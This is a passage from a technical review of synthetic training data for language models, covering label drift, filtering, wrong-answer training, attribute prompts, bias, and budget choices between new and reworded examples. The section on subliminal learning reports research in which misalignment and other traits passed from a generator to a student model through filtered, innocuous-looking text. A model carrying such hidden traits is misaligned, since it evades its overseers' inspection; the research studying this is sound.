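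The last two columns come from an audit. Ventirozos and colleagues ran 30 parsers (three for each family and three for the mixture) on 9,000 generated queries kept out of training, and all 30 failed on 927 of them. Three judge models then voted on whether each of these 927 queries expressed its intent, and rejected 345, or 37%. That rate applies only to the hardest queries, not the whole dataset. The judges were too strict. In a sample of 100 failures, they rejected 40, while one of the researchers rejected 25 after a second look at some of the disagreements.

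The most common fault was a dropped constraint, which judges mentioned in 57% of their explanations for rejections. Syntax prompts make this more likely because keyword queries leave out small words such as "under" and "from". In "BMW £10,000", the price could be a minimum or a maximum. Among the failures, judges rejected 43% of the bare noun phrases but only 26% of noun phrases that kept their prepositions, though there were just 35 of the latter. Other queries reversed a constraint, for example by turning a minimum price of £500 into "under £500". With the demographic prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes added the imaginary shopper's town to a search that had no location.

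The choice of generator seems to matter at least as much as the prompt. The judges rejected none of the 78 failures written by Qwen3-Next but 63 of the 101 written by Hunyuan-A13B. However, the two models worked from different intents.

The benefit of variety apparently outweighed a few more errors here. Each family supplied about 1,000 of the 9,000 queries. The plain prompt had the fewest rejected queries (23) and the worst parser, while the prompt with all three additions had the most (52) and the best parser. Personality offered the best trade-off, adding two points of F1 with only one more rejected query. Ventirozos and colleagues attribute this gain to a wider range of wording that leaves words such as "under" in place. However, the audit could entirely miss a common error if all the parsers had learned it from their training data, because they would have "correctly" parsed the faulty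 queries and no judge would have seen them.

### Matching the wrong reference

The same study also looked for a way to predict which data would train the best parser without using labelled test queries. Its measure turns every query into an embedding of length 1, which is a point on a high-dimensional sphere, and fits a von Mises–Fisher distribution to the points. This is the equivalent of a bell curve on a sphere:

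$$f(x) \propto e^{\kappa\, \mu \cdot x}$$

The vector $\mu$ is the average direction of the embeddings, and $\kappa$ is larger when they cluster more tightly around $\mu$. The alignment score is the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distribution for the generated queries and the distribution for a reference set of human queries. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as their directions or spreads differ more.

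The score predicted the parsers' order very well when the reference was 1,058 queries that people wrote for the study. The rank correlation was −0.917, which is negative because a lower score means a closer match. When the reference was 15,304 queries from Autotrader's live search, the correlation was −0.350, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with only nine families.

The first result is so strong partly because those 1,058 queries made up 87% of the parsers' test set. Their writers had read a description of a shopper's situation, and the queries averaged 15 words, often in the first person. Half of the live queries, by contrast, had three words or fewer. An alignment score measures resemblance to its reference, so it is a good guide only if the reference looks like the queries the student will receive.

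This also makes the modest result for syntax prompts less certain. Adding syntax brought the generated queries closer to live traffic in every comparison, so it may help Autotrader's customers more than the F1 scores indicate. Ventirozos and colleagues never scored a parser on live queries, which would have shown whether it does.

### Drift when labels become instructions

Error rates are much higher when a model rewrites labels freely. Geng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Instruction Supervision for Instruct-TTS via Controllable Diversification and Drift Filtering*, trained a Chinese text-to-speech model to follow instructions about how to speak. A language model wrote the instructions from labels on recordings, which covered properties such as accent and emotion. In a sample of 400 free rewrites, 40.4% had drifted. The generator wrote a line to be spoken instead of describing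 how to speak it in 18.3% of the sample, wrote in character in 12.7%, and changed a label in 9.4%.

Geng and colleagues then reduced drift to 15.4% with a stricter prompt that specified a persona and a sentence pattern and required every label to appear in the instruction. After a second model checked the results, with repeated votes on borderline cases, about 5% drift remained.

The paper reports a "monotonic pattern" in which less drift leads to better instruction-following, but its figures contradict this. Accuracy fell from 51.0% to 48.9% as drift dropped from 40.4% to 15.4%, then rose to 56.4% at about 5% drift. The run with the most drift also used a simpler method, without the stricter prompts or the extra training examples on pitch, speed and volume, so the three runs differ in more than drift. The last two runs differ only in the filter, so they are good evidence that filtering raised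 accuracy by 7.5 points. Even training on the data with the most drift raised accuracy from 34.5% to 51.0%.

The filter kept only 61.5% of the rewrites. If it reduced drift from 15.4% to 5%, it must have discarded about two sound rewrites for every drifted one. A simpler check that used only the second model's confidence score kept 72.3%. On the one task where Geng and colleagues compared filters, this check raised accuracy from 57.3% to 63.8%, and the full filter raised it to 65.4%. Losing sound rewrites probably did little harm because the generator had written up to 24 versions for each set of labels.

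### When wrong answers still teach

In one recent experiment, a model trained only on wrong samples outperformed one trained on correct samples. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own attempts at 1,833 hard programming problems, each of which it had solved at most twice in 64 tries. Because ordinary repeated attempts tend to use the same strategy, they first had the model propose several approaches, either as a list with probabilities (verbalized sampling) or as separate paths through a tree of decisions (a method they call GROOT). The model then wrote a full solution for each approach, as if it had thought of the approach itself.

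The table covers four attempts per problem. The first two columns give the share of hard problems that the student solved at least once in 64 tries. The new sources are two benchmarks that were not used in training. The last column gives single-try accuracy on all problems in those benchmarks, including the easier ones.

| Training data | Hard problems, new sources | Hard problems, same source | All problems, one try |
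|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 21.9% | 21.8% |
| Ordinary attempts, correct | 5.2% | 19.8% | 21.4% |
| Ordinary attempts, wrong | 5.5% | 20.2% | 21.6% |
| Tree of approaches, wrong | 12.8% | 26.4% | 19.9% |
| List of approaches, wrong | 14.8% | 29.1% | 19.7% |
| Tree of approaches, correct | 15.5% | 30.5% | 20.6% |
| List of approaches, correct | 17.5% | 30.2% | 20.9% |
| Ordinary attempts by a 235B model, correct | 12.4% | 36.5% | 19.9% |

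On hard problems from new sources, student models trained on either set of varied but wrong attempts did better than one trained on correct solutions from a model almost 60 times as large. The tree's lead is too small to rely on, especially since the student trained on the larger model's solutions reached 13.4% when it was allowed longer answers. On problems from the same source as the training data, the larger model's solutions gave clearly better results.

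The improvement also requires many tries and a way to recognise a correct one. With a single try on the full benchmarks, the students trained on varied wrong attempts did slightly worse than the untrained model. They had apparently learned to try more approaches, which helps when the usual approach fails but slightly hurts when the usual approach would have worked.

Correct attempts were still better than wrong ones, by 2.7 points for both methods, even though there were only about 200 correct examples and there must have been around 7,000 wrong ones. The number of wrong attempts alone does not explain why they helped, because a similar number of ordinary wrong attempts made almost no difference.

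Wrong answers can also help by covering problems for which the dataset has no correct answers. In *OpenCodeReasoning*, Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter student on programming solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The student scored 47.0% on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, when trained on 151,251 solutions that passed their tests, 52.3% when trained on the same number that failed, and 54.1% when trained on the whole set of 445,618. Because the failed solutions came from harder questions, the comparison shows that a correctness filter can make a dataset too easy, not that being wrong was an advantage.

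A third reason is that a long solution with a wrong answer can contain many sound steps. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that such solutions can teach a student model more than correct human-written ones, and adds that model-written text is closer to what the student would write.

None of this applies to an error that repeats. *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training Llama 3.1 8B on solutions that all contained the same mathematical misconception also made it worse at problems where the misconception was irrelevant, although mixing in correct examples prevented most of the damage. Dropped constraints are more like this case than like a failed program. If short queries regularly leave out the word "under", the parser is repeatedly trained on the same false rule, and a short query contains no other reasoning for it to learn from.

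### What each repair removes

Designers can prevent errors with a stricter prompt, correct them afterwards, or discard the faulty samples. A stricter prompt wastes no samples, but it prevents only the errors that designers foresee. For car searches, Ventirozos and colleagues recommend using personality prompts by default and, when the prompt also varies the syntax, checking that the output keeps words such as "under".

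Correction keeps variety that a filter would remove. Chung and colleagues relabelled texts without discarding any, and the editing step in BARE fixed maths problems without making them more alike. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) also keeps some wrong attempts and joins them to corrected ones, so that the student model trains on both the mistake and its correction. It uses more wrong attempts for problems that produce many different errors.

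For code, a program can test each solution and remove any that crash or give wrong results. But a sound task is also lost if its only solution is bad. *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) reduces this risk by generating three solution-test pairs for each task and keeping the first pair that works. A wrong solution still passes if the model has made the same mistake in the test. *UCoder* (2025) reports that selecting solutions by running them and looking for consensus improved quality without reducing diversity. However, its diversity measures describe the code that remained, so they might not reveal a loss of hard problems like the one Ahmad and colleagues found.

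A similar check in mathematics compares the answers of several solutions. Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *FLAMES*, compared six ways of filtering the same 150,000 generated problems, each with three solutions by a specialised maths model. Some of these methods first asked a model whether the problem was solvable. The scores are a 7-billion-parameter student's average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH, first when trained on all the problems each method kept and then when trained on 45,000 of them.

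| Filter | Problems kept | Accuracy, all kept | Accuracy, 45,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers agree | 45,000 | 69.7% | 69.7% |
| Judged solvable, best-rated solution | 70,000 | 71.2% | 69.6% |
| Judged solvable, first solution | 70,000 | 71.2% | 69.4% |
| At least two answers agree | 90,000 | 72.0% | 69.1% |
| None, first solution | 150,000 | 73.0% | 69.6% |
| None, majority answer where there is one | 150,000 | 73.7% | 69.8% |

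When the datasets had equal numbers of problems, the choice of filter made almost no difference. The strict filters did worse overall because they discarded so many problems. The solvability check was particularly unreliable, rejecting 30% of the genuine problems in the MATH test set and half of those at the highest difficulty level. The best method kept every problem and chose a more reliable solution when it could.

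Answer quality still matters when it falls across the whole dataset. When Seegmiller and colleagues used a weaker model to write the solutions, the student's accuracy dropped from 56.4% to 49.3% on MATH but rose slightly on the easier GSM8K. Filtering also failed to help in other large datasets. *OpenThoughts* (2025) found no answer filter that beat keeping everything, and *OpenMMReasoner* (2025) reports that removing samples by difficulty or length lowered performance, which it attributes to less varied answers.

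The main exception is the answer check in CoT-Self-Instruct, which discarded about two fifths of the questions and still produced a better student. That student was trained by reinforcement learning, so a wrong stored answer would leave correct reasoning unrewarded and might reward a mistake. The student also had no worked solutions from which it could still learn sound steps when the final answer was wrong. Strict answer checks therefore make more sense for reinforcement learning than for training on written solutions.

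## Whether attribute prompts correct the generator's biases

Yu and colleagues proposed AttrPrompt to reduce bias as well as to add variety. Bias can mean several things here. Suppose a model writes questions for the airline's help desk. If nearly all of them concern American airports, the coverage is skewed. If the baggage questions always sound angry, the student may learn to label any angry message "baggage", which is a spurious link between an attribute and a label. The student may also pick up the generator's opinions or preferences, even on subjects the questions never mention. Attributes let a designer control coverage directly and can break spurious links the designer knows about, but they probably do little about inherited opinions or preferences.

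### Where the generated news takes place

To measure coverage, Yu and colleagues checked which continent the New York Times articles were about. They hand-labelled 100 real articles, 100 from plain prompts and 100 from attribute-based prompts, with "unknown" as an option. To analyse the full datasets, they trained a classifier on the attribute-based articles, using the continent named in each prompt as the label. These labels were mostly right, since ChatGPT had followed the location instruction in 96% of the hand-labelled attribute-based articles.

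The classifier assigned 68.01% of the articles from plain prompts to North America and 0.69% to Africa. When the program picked one of six continents at random for each article, the spread was nearly even, which was inevitable if ChatGPT followed the instruction.

The figures for plain prompts are rough. The classifier's labels matched the hand labels for 96% of the real articles and 95% of the attribute-based ones, but for only 82% of the articles from plain prompts. More of the plain-prompt articles had no clear location, and a classifier trained only on the six continents presumably assigned them one anyway. The 18% error rate is far larger than Africa's 0.69% share, so that share could be quite inaccurate, though the gap between the two continents is too wide to be explained by classifier error.

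The real articles were also heavily skewed towards North America, as one would expect from an American newspaper, so the generator had roughly reproduced a real pattern overall. For single topics, though, it could get the pattern backwards, which a check of the whole dataset would not show. Real tennis articles were about North America much more often than Oceania, while the opposite was true of articles from plain prompts, perhaps because ChatGPT often wrote about the Australian Open.

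Yu and colleagues report the student's results by topic but not by location, so it is unclear whether the even spread of locations made the student better at classifying African news, or how much it contributed to the overall gain in accuracy.

### Even coverage or true coverage

An even spread corrects the generator's bias only if the data should be even. Suppose 90% of the airline's questions are about domestic flights and 10% are about international ones, and the test set has the same split. The designer can generate 1,000 training samples. For illustration, let the student's error rate on each group be $3/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of training samples from that group, and assume that samples from one group do not help with the other.

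| Domestic / international samples | Accuracy, domestic | Accuracy, international | Overall, 90/10 test | Overall, 50/50 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 / 100 | 90.0% | 70.0% | 88.0% | 80.0% |
| 800 / 200 | 89.4% | 78.8% | 88.3% | 84.1% |
| 500 / 500 | 86.6% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 86.6% |

The even split raises accuracy on international questions by 16.6 points and lowers it on domestic ones by 3.4. Domestic questions count nine times as much in the 90/10 test, so overall accuracy falls. It would rise only if the gain on international questions were more than nine times the loss on domestic ones.

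The best split gives the smaller group more than its true share, because extra samples help most where there are few. With this error formula, the best number of samples for a group is proportional to its share of the test raised to the power ⅔, which gives about 81% domestic and 19% international. Samples from one group usually help with the other too, so the choice of split should matter less in practice.

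As the last column shows, a balanced test favours balanced training data. The test set was evenly split across topics, which gave AttrPrompt's evenly split data an advantage over the very uneven real articles. The student trained on attribute-based data had the best F1 on ten of the 26 topics, including the four rarest, and the student trained on real articles had the best on 13. Real training data would probably have compared better if the test had used the newspaper's true mix of topics.

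Some newer systems aim for realistic proportions instead. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes a persona generator that draws each person's region from weights meant to match the real users of AI, and draws mostly ages from 25 to 35. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes personas drawn from census and administrative statistics. Developers must still choose which population to match, since personas that match a country's residents may be a poor match for an airline's customers. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) warns that a dataset's distance from official statistics depends on the reference chosen, and that populations change while a released dataset stays the same. In a review of 63 persona studies, *Whose Personae?* (2025) found that only 35% explicitly addressed representativeness.

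### Breaking false links and true ones

Attributes have a clearer advantage against spurious links. If the program draws attribute value $a$ from the same distribution $q(a)$ for every label $c$, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(c \mid a) = \frac{q(a)\,p(c)}{q(a)} = p(c)$$

When an attribute such as tone is drawn at random, knowing its value doesn't help predict the label. An angry message, for example, is no more likely to be about baggage than about fares. But this holds only for the attributes in the prompt, and only if the generator expresses each value the same way for every label.

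Generated data can contain a very strong link between wording and label if nobody thought to prevent it. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, had GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B recreate part of a well-known collection of sentence pairs. Each model read a sentence and wrote others that were definitely true, possibly true or definitely false given the first. For "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", GPT-4's false sentence was "Two women are swimming in a pool". GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in about 134,000 pairs.

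Proebsting and Poliak then trained BERT classifiers on the second sentence alone. Without the first sentence, they should get only about one in three right. The classifiers reached 86–96% accuracy on the generated data and 72% on the human-written original, so both contain shortcuts, but the generated data contains more.

An audit of the labels would not have revealed the problem. The researchers agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels in a sample of 300 pairs, a slightly higher rate than for the human-written data. Output-first generation, which Self-Instruct uses to balance the number of examples per label, would not have helped either, because the fault is in the examples' content. A designer who knew about the pools could draw a random activity for each false sentence, but discovering them takes a test like this one, in which a classifier sees only the part of the input that should not reveal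 the label.

Drawing attributes independently also removes links that are real. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, audited a million synthetic Korean personas released by the chip maker NVIDIA. Taken one at a time, age, sex and province matched official statistics closely. But the dataset's documentation states that sex, income, education and field of study each influence a persona's occupation independently, without interactions. Several combinations turned out to be far from reality:

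- Women make up 29% of machine operators among the personas and 10% in official statistics. Among managers, the shares are 40% and 19%.
- Among graduates in education, 40% of the personas have professional jobs, compared with 83% in a survey of real graduates.
- Bae estimates that 26–29% of Korean men aged 19 to 22 are on active military service, because of conscription. Among male personas aged 19 to 25, only 1.1% are, which is fewer than among those aged 31 to 35.

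Sex and occupation were less strongly linked in the personas than in official statistics, with a Cramér's V of 0.21 compared with 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exact figure depends on how one sorts free-text job titles into categories, and the survey of graduates covers a somewhat different population from the personas. The problem also varied by country. In the American set, women's share of construction labourers was more than twelve times the official figure, while none of the French occupation groups crossed Bae's threshold.

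Bae treats these gaps as a loss of fidelity and does not judge whether they are fair. For training data, weakening the link between sex and occupation may even be desirable, since a student model should not learn that every machine operator is a man. The missing conscripts are harder to justify. Drawing every attribute independently breaks all the links between attributes, so a designer has to decide which ones to keep.

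### What the generator fills in

AttrPrompt could produce an even spread of locations because its list of continents was complete. When a model chooses the values itself, its biases return. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) took 826 sets of answers to a personality questionnaire and asked five models, all from 2024 or earlier, to invent a person to fit each set. Of the people GPT-4o invented, 98.98% were white and 0.05% were Black. Women made up 91% of the people GPT-3.5 invented but 26% of GPT-4o's, so the skew depends on the model.

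Amidei and colleagues also changed the answers to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a scale associated with coldness and impulsiveness. The share of LGBTQ+ people among GPT-4o's personas rose from 29.93% to 94.12%. A designer could easily introduce this stereotype by accident, since the prompt specified only personality. With GPT-3.5, the share rose only from 0.14% to 0.31%.

Basing the personas on survey data does not necessarily solve this. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) used variables from an international survey of values, and its personas still over-represented North America, Europe and people aged 30 to 49.

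Even when the designer sets an attribute's value, the generator can write a caricature. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had five open models write self-descriptions for personas from 15 combinations of gender and ethnicity. The texts for nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were less varied than the others and contained more words that set the group apart. All the prompts were in English, but up to 10.5% of the responses for Hispanic personas were in another language, compared with at most 0.8% for any other ethnic group.

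Sampling groups equally often therefore does not make the text about them equally varied, because the generator can write much more narrowly about some groups than others. A student model trained on as many examples of Hispanic customers as of any other group could still learn a stereotype of them. Location attributes have the same problem. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026) cites earlier work in which models often called non-Western cultures "traditional" but rarely used the word for Western ones. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that models prompted to answer as people from a given country did not shift far enough towards that country's values, and that their answers varied much less than those of real respondents.

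The wording of the prompt makes some difference. Lutz and colleagues found less stereotyping when the prompt implied the group through a name, such as "Ms. Garcia", or gave the details as an interview. A larger model did not guarantee better results, as Llama 3.3 70B did worse than the much smaller OLMo 2 7B.

The generator also has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect by simulating American elections. They drew each persona's age, sex, race and state from census data, then had models add progressively more detail. The simulated votes were closest to the real results when the personas contained only the census data. As the models added more, the votes shifted left, until every state voted Democratic in the simulated 2024 election. The demographics were the same in all versions,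 so the shift came from the added details. These were simulated votes, not training data, but a student model trained on text by such personas would presumably learn the same slant.

### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Skews in generated text can affect a student model's behaviour. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a mixture of real biographies and its own generated ones, most of which contained deliberate gender stereotypes. The model became better at recognising men's professions and worse at recognising women's. When it recommended candidates for jobs, however, the largest disparities came from a neutral prompt that neither mentioned gender nor balanced it, which is a good argument for making gender an attribute. The bias grew over repeated rounds of training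 on the model's own output and eventually lowered results for the majority groups too.

A student model can also inherit a trait from text that shows no sign of it. Cloud and colleagues discovered this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes how Cloud's team told a model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. The team filtered out any reference to the trait and trained a second copy of the model on the numbers. That copy then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broad misalignment, a general tendency towards harmful behaviour, passed through number sequences in the same way.

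In the original experiments, the effect largely depended on the generator and the student having the same base model. A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from weights $\theta_0$, and a small change $\delta$ gives the generator its trait. Let $J$ describe how the model's output on some training prompt changes with its weights. The generator's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$. If training reduces the squared difference with step size $\eta$, the student's weights move by about $\eta J^\top J\delta$, and

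$$\delta \cdot \big(\eta J^\top J \delta\big) = \eta\,\lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The step never points away from $\delta$, whatever the prompt is about, so imitating the generator on numbers also tends to move the student towards the generator's other traits. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because its $J$ is different. It applies only loosely when the trait comes from an instruction, as it did with the owls.

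Later work found that a shared base model matters a lot but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of tests with small open models. When generator and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more strongly than any control student did, by a median of 35.3 points. When the two differed in starting weights and pretraining data order, only 19% did, by a median of 0.8 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap for larger models. A Qwen student and a Llama student were trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model that preferred cats. The Qwen student then named cats in 57–80% of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent.

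Paraphrasing can also pass on the generator's biases. Gisler and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it reword 1,000 sentences about unrelated subjects. A second model discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and a filter removed words associated with the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the paraphrases. Its preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points and for eagles by 11.1, relative to a model trained on neutral paraphrases. The effect was small for elephants and wolves, and not significant for owls. When the original sentences insulted dolphins, the preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports the same kind of transfer with a Llama model that reworded the Alpaca data.

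It is unclear how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to LoRA, a method that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights instead of the weights themselves. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing. However, Tang and colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of a small Pythia model, so LoRA is not essential. The effect may still well be weaker in ordinary use than in experiments designed to produce it.

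More varied attributes may not remove such traits, because they change what the generator writes about but not the weights that choose its words. New wording did not remove them in the paraphrase experiment, where the trait must have passed through the wording itself. The signal can also be spread across a whole dataset. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the Pythia sequences with one sampled according to how often the biased generator used each number, and 40–92% of the transfer remained. None of these experiments used attribute-based prompts, so more variety might still dilute the signal.

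A more promising precaution is to use a generator with a different base model from the student's. The original Self-Instruct is the most exposed because it trained GPT-3 on its own output. Using a different base model does not help with opinions that the text expresses openly, and *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites evidence that hidden traits pass between model families more easily in ordinary language than in numbers. Since inspecting the text may reveal nothing, Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model for unwanted traits.

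## New examples or reworded ones: fine-tuning with few seeds and a fixed budget

Most of the experiments so far compare one method with a plain prompt, which is little help to someone with 100 examples and a limited budget who must decide whether the generator should write new examples or reword the old ones. A few studies compare these two options using the same seeds and the same student model.

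### Three ways to spend the same queries

The most direct comparison comes from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Chan, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Cost and Effectiveness of Synthetic Data Generation Strategies for LLMs*, started from questions without answers and had Llama 3.1 70B expand them in three ways:

- New answers: the generator answers each seed question many times, with different reasoning.
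- Rephrased questions: it rewords a seed question and answers the new version. This is paraphrase augmentation.
- New questions: it reads seed questions, writes one with a different answer, checks that it is answerable, and answers it. This is close to Self-Instruct. From "How many times does Earth rotate on its axis in one day?" it might write a question about the Moon.

The tasks were school maths (GSM8K), turning questions into SQL queries (Spider) and school science (ARC-Challenge). Chan and colleagues used 100 seeds, 1,000 seeds or the full training set (7,500 for maths, 7,000 for SQL and 3,000 for science), and generated between 1,000 and 100,000 samples. The student model was Llama 2 7B Chat.

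A new answer costs one query to the generator. A rephrased or new question costs two, because the generator has to write the question and then answer it. To compare budgets across seed sets, Chan and colleagues define

$$\text{budget ratio} = \frac{\text{number of queries}}{\text{number of seed questions}}$$

Suppose the airline has 100 seed questions and can afford 5,000 queries, a ratio of 50 queries per seed. It can generate either 50 new answers to each seed question or 2,500 new questions with one answer each. With 1,000 seeds, the same budget gives a ratio of 5.

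Chan and colleagues publish the student's accuracy for equal numbers of samples. Matching their GSM8K results by number of queries instead gives this table:

| Seeds | Queries | Budget ratio | New answers | Rephrased questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,000 | 50 | 32.0% | 29.4% | 33.0% |
| 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 34.1% | 41.5% | 46.3% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 32.1% | 41.2% | 48.3% |
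| 1,000 | 5,000 | 5 | 41.0% | 37.5% | 36.4% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 50 | 53.7% | 52.7% | 56.5% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 52.7% | 55.0% | 61.3% |
| 7,500 | 5,000 | 0.7 | 47.7% | 38.6% | 37.4% |
| 7,500 | 50,000 | 7 | 60.5% | 59.7% | 58.9% |
| 7,500 | 100,000 | 13 | 65.8% | 62.5% | 66.5% |

New answers are the best choice when the ratio is low, because they cost half as much and the student has seen few solutions to each question. Once every question has dozens of answers, more add little and can lower accuracy. With 100 SQL seeds, accuracy fell from 49.3% with 10,000 new answers to 40.7% with 100,000, while 100,000 new questions gave 71.2%.

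To find where the best choice changes, Chan and colleagues fitted curves to the results. The benefit of repeated queries on the same seeds depends on the factor

$$1 - e^{-r/R^*}$$

where $r$ is the budget ratio and a larger $R^*$ means that the benefit fades more slowly. For maths, $R^*$ was 27 for new answers, 79 for rephrased questions and 386 for new questions. For science, rephrasing faded fastest, with an $R^*$ of 11.

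With 100 seeds, the best choice changed from new answers to new questions at 27 to 51 queries per seed, depending on the task, or roughly 3,000 to 5,000 queries in total. With 1,000 seeds, it changed at an average of 17.6 queries per seed, or about 17,600 in total, and with the full sets at 16.4 per seed. The number of queries per seed at which the best choice changes is therefore not fixed.

Rephrasing did poorly when each method used the same number of queries. It came first in only one of the 36 such comparisons that the published figures allow across the three tasks, for science with all the seeds and 100,000 queries. This may be unfair to rephrasing, because someone whose seeds already have answers could attach those to the rephrased questions and halve the number of queries. Chan and colleagues assumed that no answers were available, so they did not test this. With 100 maths seeds and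 equal numbers of samples rather than queries, rephrased questions beat new answers at every dataset size.

Rephrasing also works with a weak generator. In a test with 1,000 maths seeds, Chan and colleagues used smaller models to write the questions, while the 70B model still wrote all the answers. When Llama 2 7B wrote new questions, accuracy was about 15% lower than with any other model, but its rephrased questions worked about as well as before. Accuracy didn't drop this way with the two 8-billion-parameter models from the Llama 3 family, so the problem is with very weak generators rather than small ones in general.

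For SQL, Chan and colleagues discarded every response that disagreed with the human answer, then trained the student on the rest. This made no significant difference, whether or not they made up for the lost samples. The filter removed about 10% of the questions altogether, because the generator had failed to answer them correctly. They could not run the same test on new questions, which have no human answer to compare with.

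### Tests with newer models

Llama 2 7B was already old in 2024 and solved only 15% of the maths problems before training. Chan and colleagues repeated the maths experiment with Mistral 7B as the student, although it also dates from 2023. They found the change at a ratio of 12, within the range of 8 to 26 for Llama 2 with 1,000 seeds.

A later study with stronger models, *When Does Generating More Help?* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026), found a different result for new questions. It used 1,833 maths and 2,010 physics questions at graduate level, each with a known answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered each question until it had 32 correct solutions, and the main student was Qwen2-7B. DeepSeek-V3.1 also wrote roughly four new questions per seed, in the style of Evol-Instruct. With the same number of answers per question, the new questions produced a better student, but they also gave it four times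 as much data. With the same number of training examples, more answers to the original questions worked better.

This was still true at 32 examples per seed, where the results from Scale AI would favour new questions. Several differences could explain the disagreement. Guo and colleagues could check every solution to a seed question against a reliable answer, but for generated questions they had only the generator's own answer. Graduate-level questions are also harder to write than school maths questions. Guo and colleagues answered each new question up to eight times, while Chan and colleagues wrote a fresh question for every sample. Guo and colleagues say that generating more questions might still be worthwhile.

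Guo and colleagues also explain why repeated answers should eventually stop helping. Suppose a useful step of reasoning appears in any one answer with probability $q$. After $r$ answers, the student has still not seen it with probability $(1-q)^r$. It soon sees the common steps, while the rare ones keep turning up slowly. If many steps are rare, accuracy follows approximately

$$P(r) = P_\infty - A\,r^{-\alpha}$$

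where $P_\infty$ is the best accuracy that this generator and these questions can produce. Fitted on up to 16 answers per question, the formula predicted the results for 32 with an average error of 0.45 points. A straight line on a logarithmic scale had an error of 0.54, so the data hardly show the ceiling yet. Going from 16 to 32 answers still raised the student's maths accuracy from 39.8% to 42.4%.

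Other attempts to get more from the same seeds made little difference. In maths, eight variations, including other temperatures, personas and repaired solutions, changed accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.35 points on average. In physics, having the generator answer as a random persona made the wording more varied but lowered the student's best result by 0.8 points.

*OpenThoughts* also supports using several answers per question. Each of its experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B on 31,600 examples. With science questions and exact duplicates removed, 16 answers per question led to an average score of 36.2%, compared with 35.0% for one answer. About 2,000 questions were therefore enough to match more than 30,000. *OpenMMReasoner* reports a larger gain, from 50.5 to 55.2, from using eight verified answers per question instead of one, but that also made the dataset eight times as large.

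More real questions are better still, at least in the study by Guo and colleagues, which compared using a quarter, half and all of the seeds at equal numbers of examples. In physics, using all the seeds was best at every budget. In maths, it made no difference at smaller budgets but was best at larger ones. The advantage also appeared with Qwen3-4B as the student and questions from a mixture of sciences.

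But real data costs much more. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), a human-labelled example costs an estimated $1.30 and a generated one costs between one and two cents. Each example was a pair of responses with the better one labelled, and the examples were used to train three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters for helpfulness and summarisation. At every budget up to $1,000, generated data did at least as well as human data, but its benefit levelled off after a few hundred dollars. For helpfulness, $13,000 of human data produced better results in two of the three models than any amount of generated data tested. For summarisation, human data never caught up. Mixing the two kinds of data did not help. These results concern human judgements of responses, so they are only a loose guide to how much to pay for seed questions.

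### Paraphrases against cheap word edits

For classification, some alternatives to paraphrasing with a language model take much less compute. One is contextual word insertion, in which a program puts gaps at random places in a sentence and BERT fills them with likely words. *LLMs vs Established Text Augmentation Techniques for Classification* (Cegin, Simko and Brusilovsky, 2024) compared word insertion and back-translation with paraphrasing by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B. The comparison used six datasets of news, reviews and requests, with 5 to 100 seeds per label and up to 15 new versions of each seed. Testing every combination on three small classifiers took 267,300 fine-tuning runs.

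Generating fifteen versions of 100 seeds per label cost about $5 with a language model, $3 with back-translation and $0.30 with word insertion. In a manual check of a tenth of the data, all the paraphrases kept the original meaning and label, as did 95–97% of the texts with inserted words. Back-translation was almost as accurate as paraphrasing, but about 80% of its output was duplicates.

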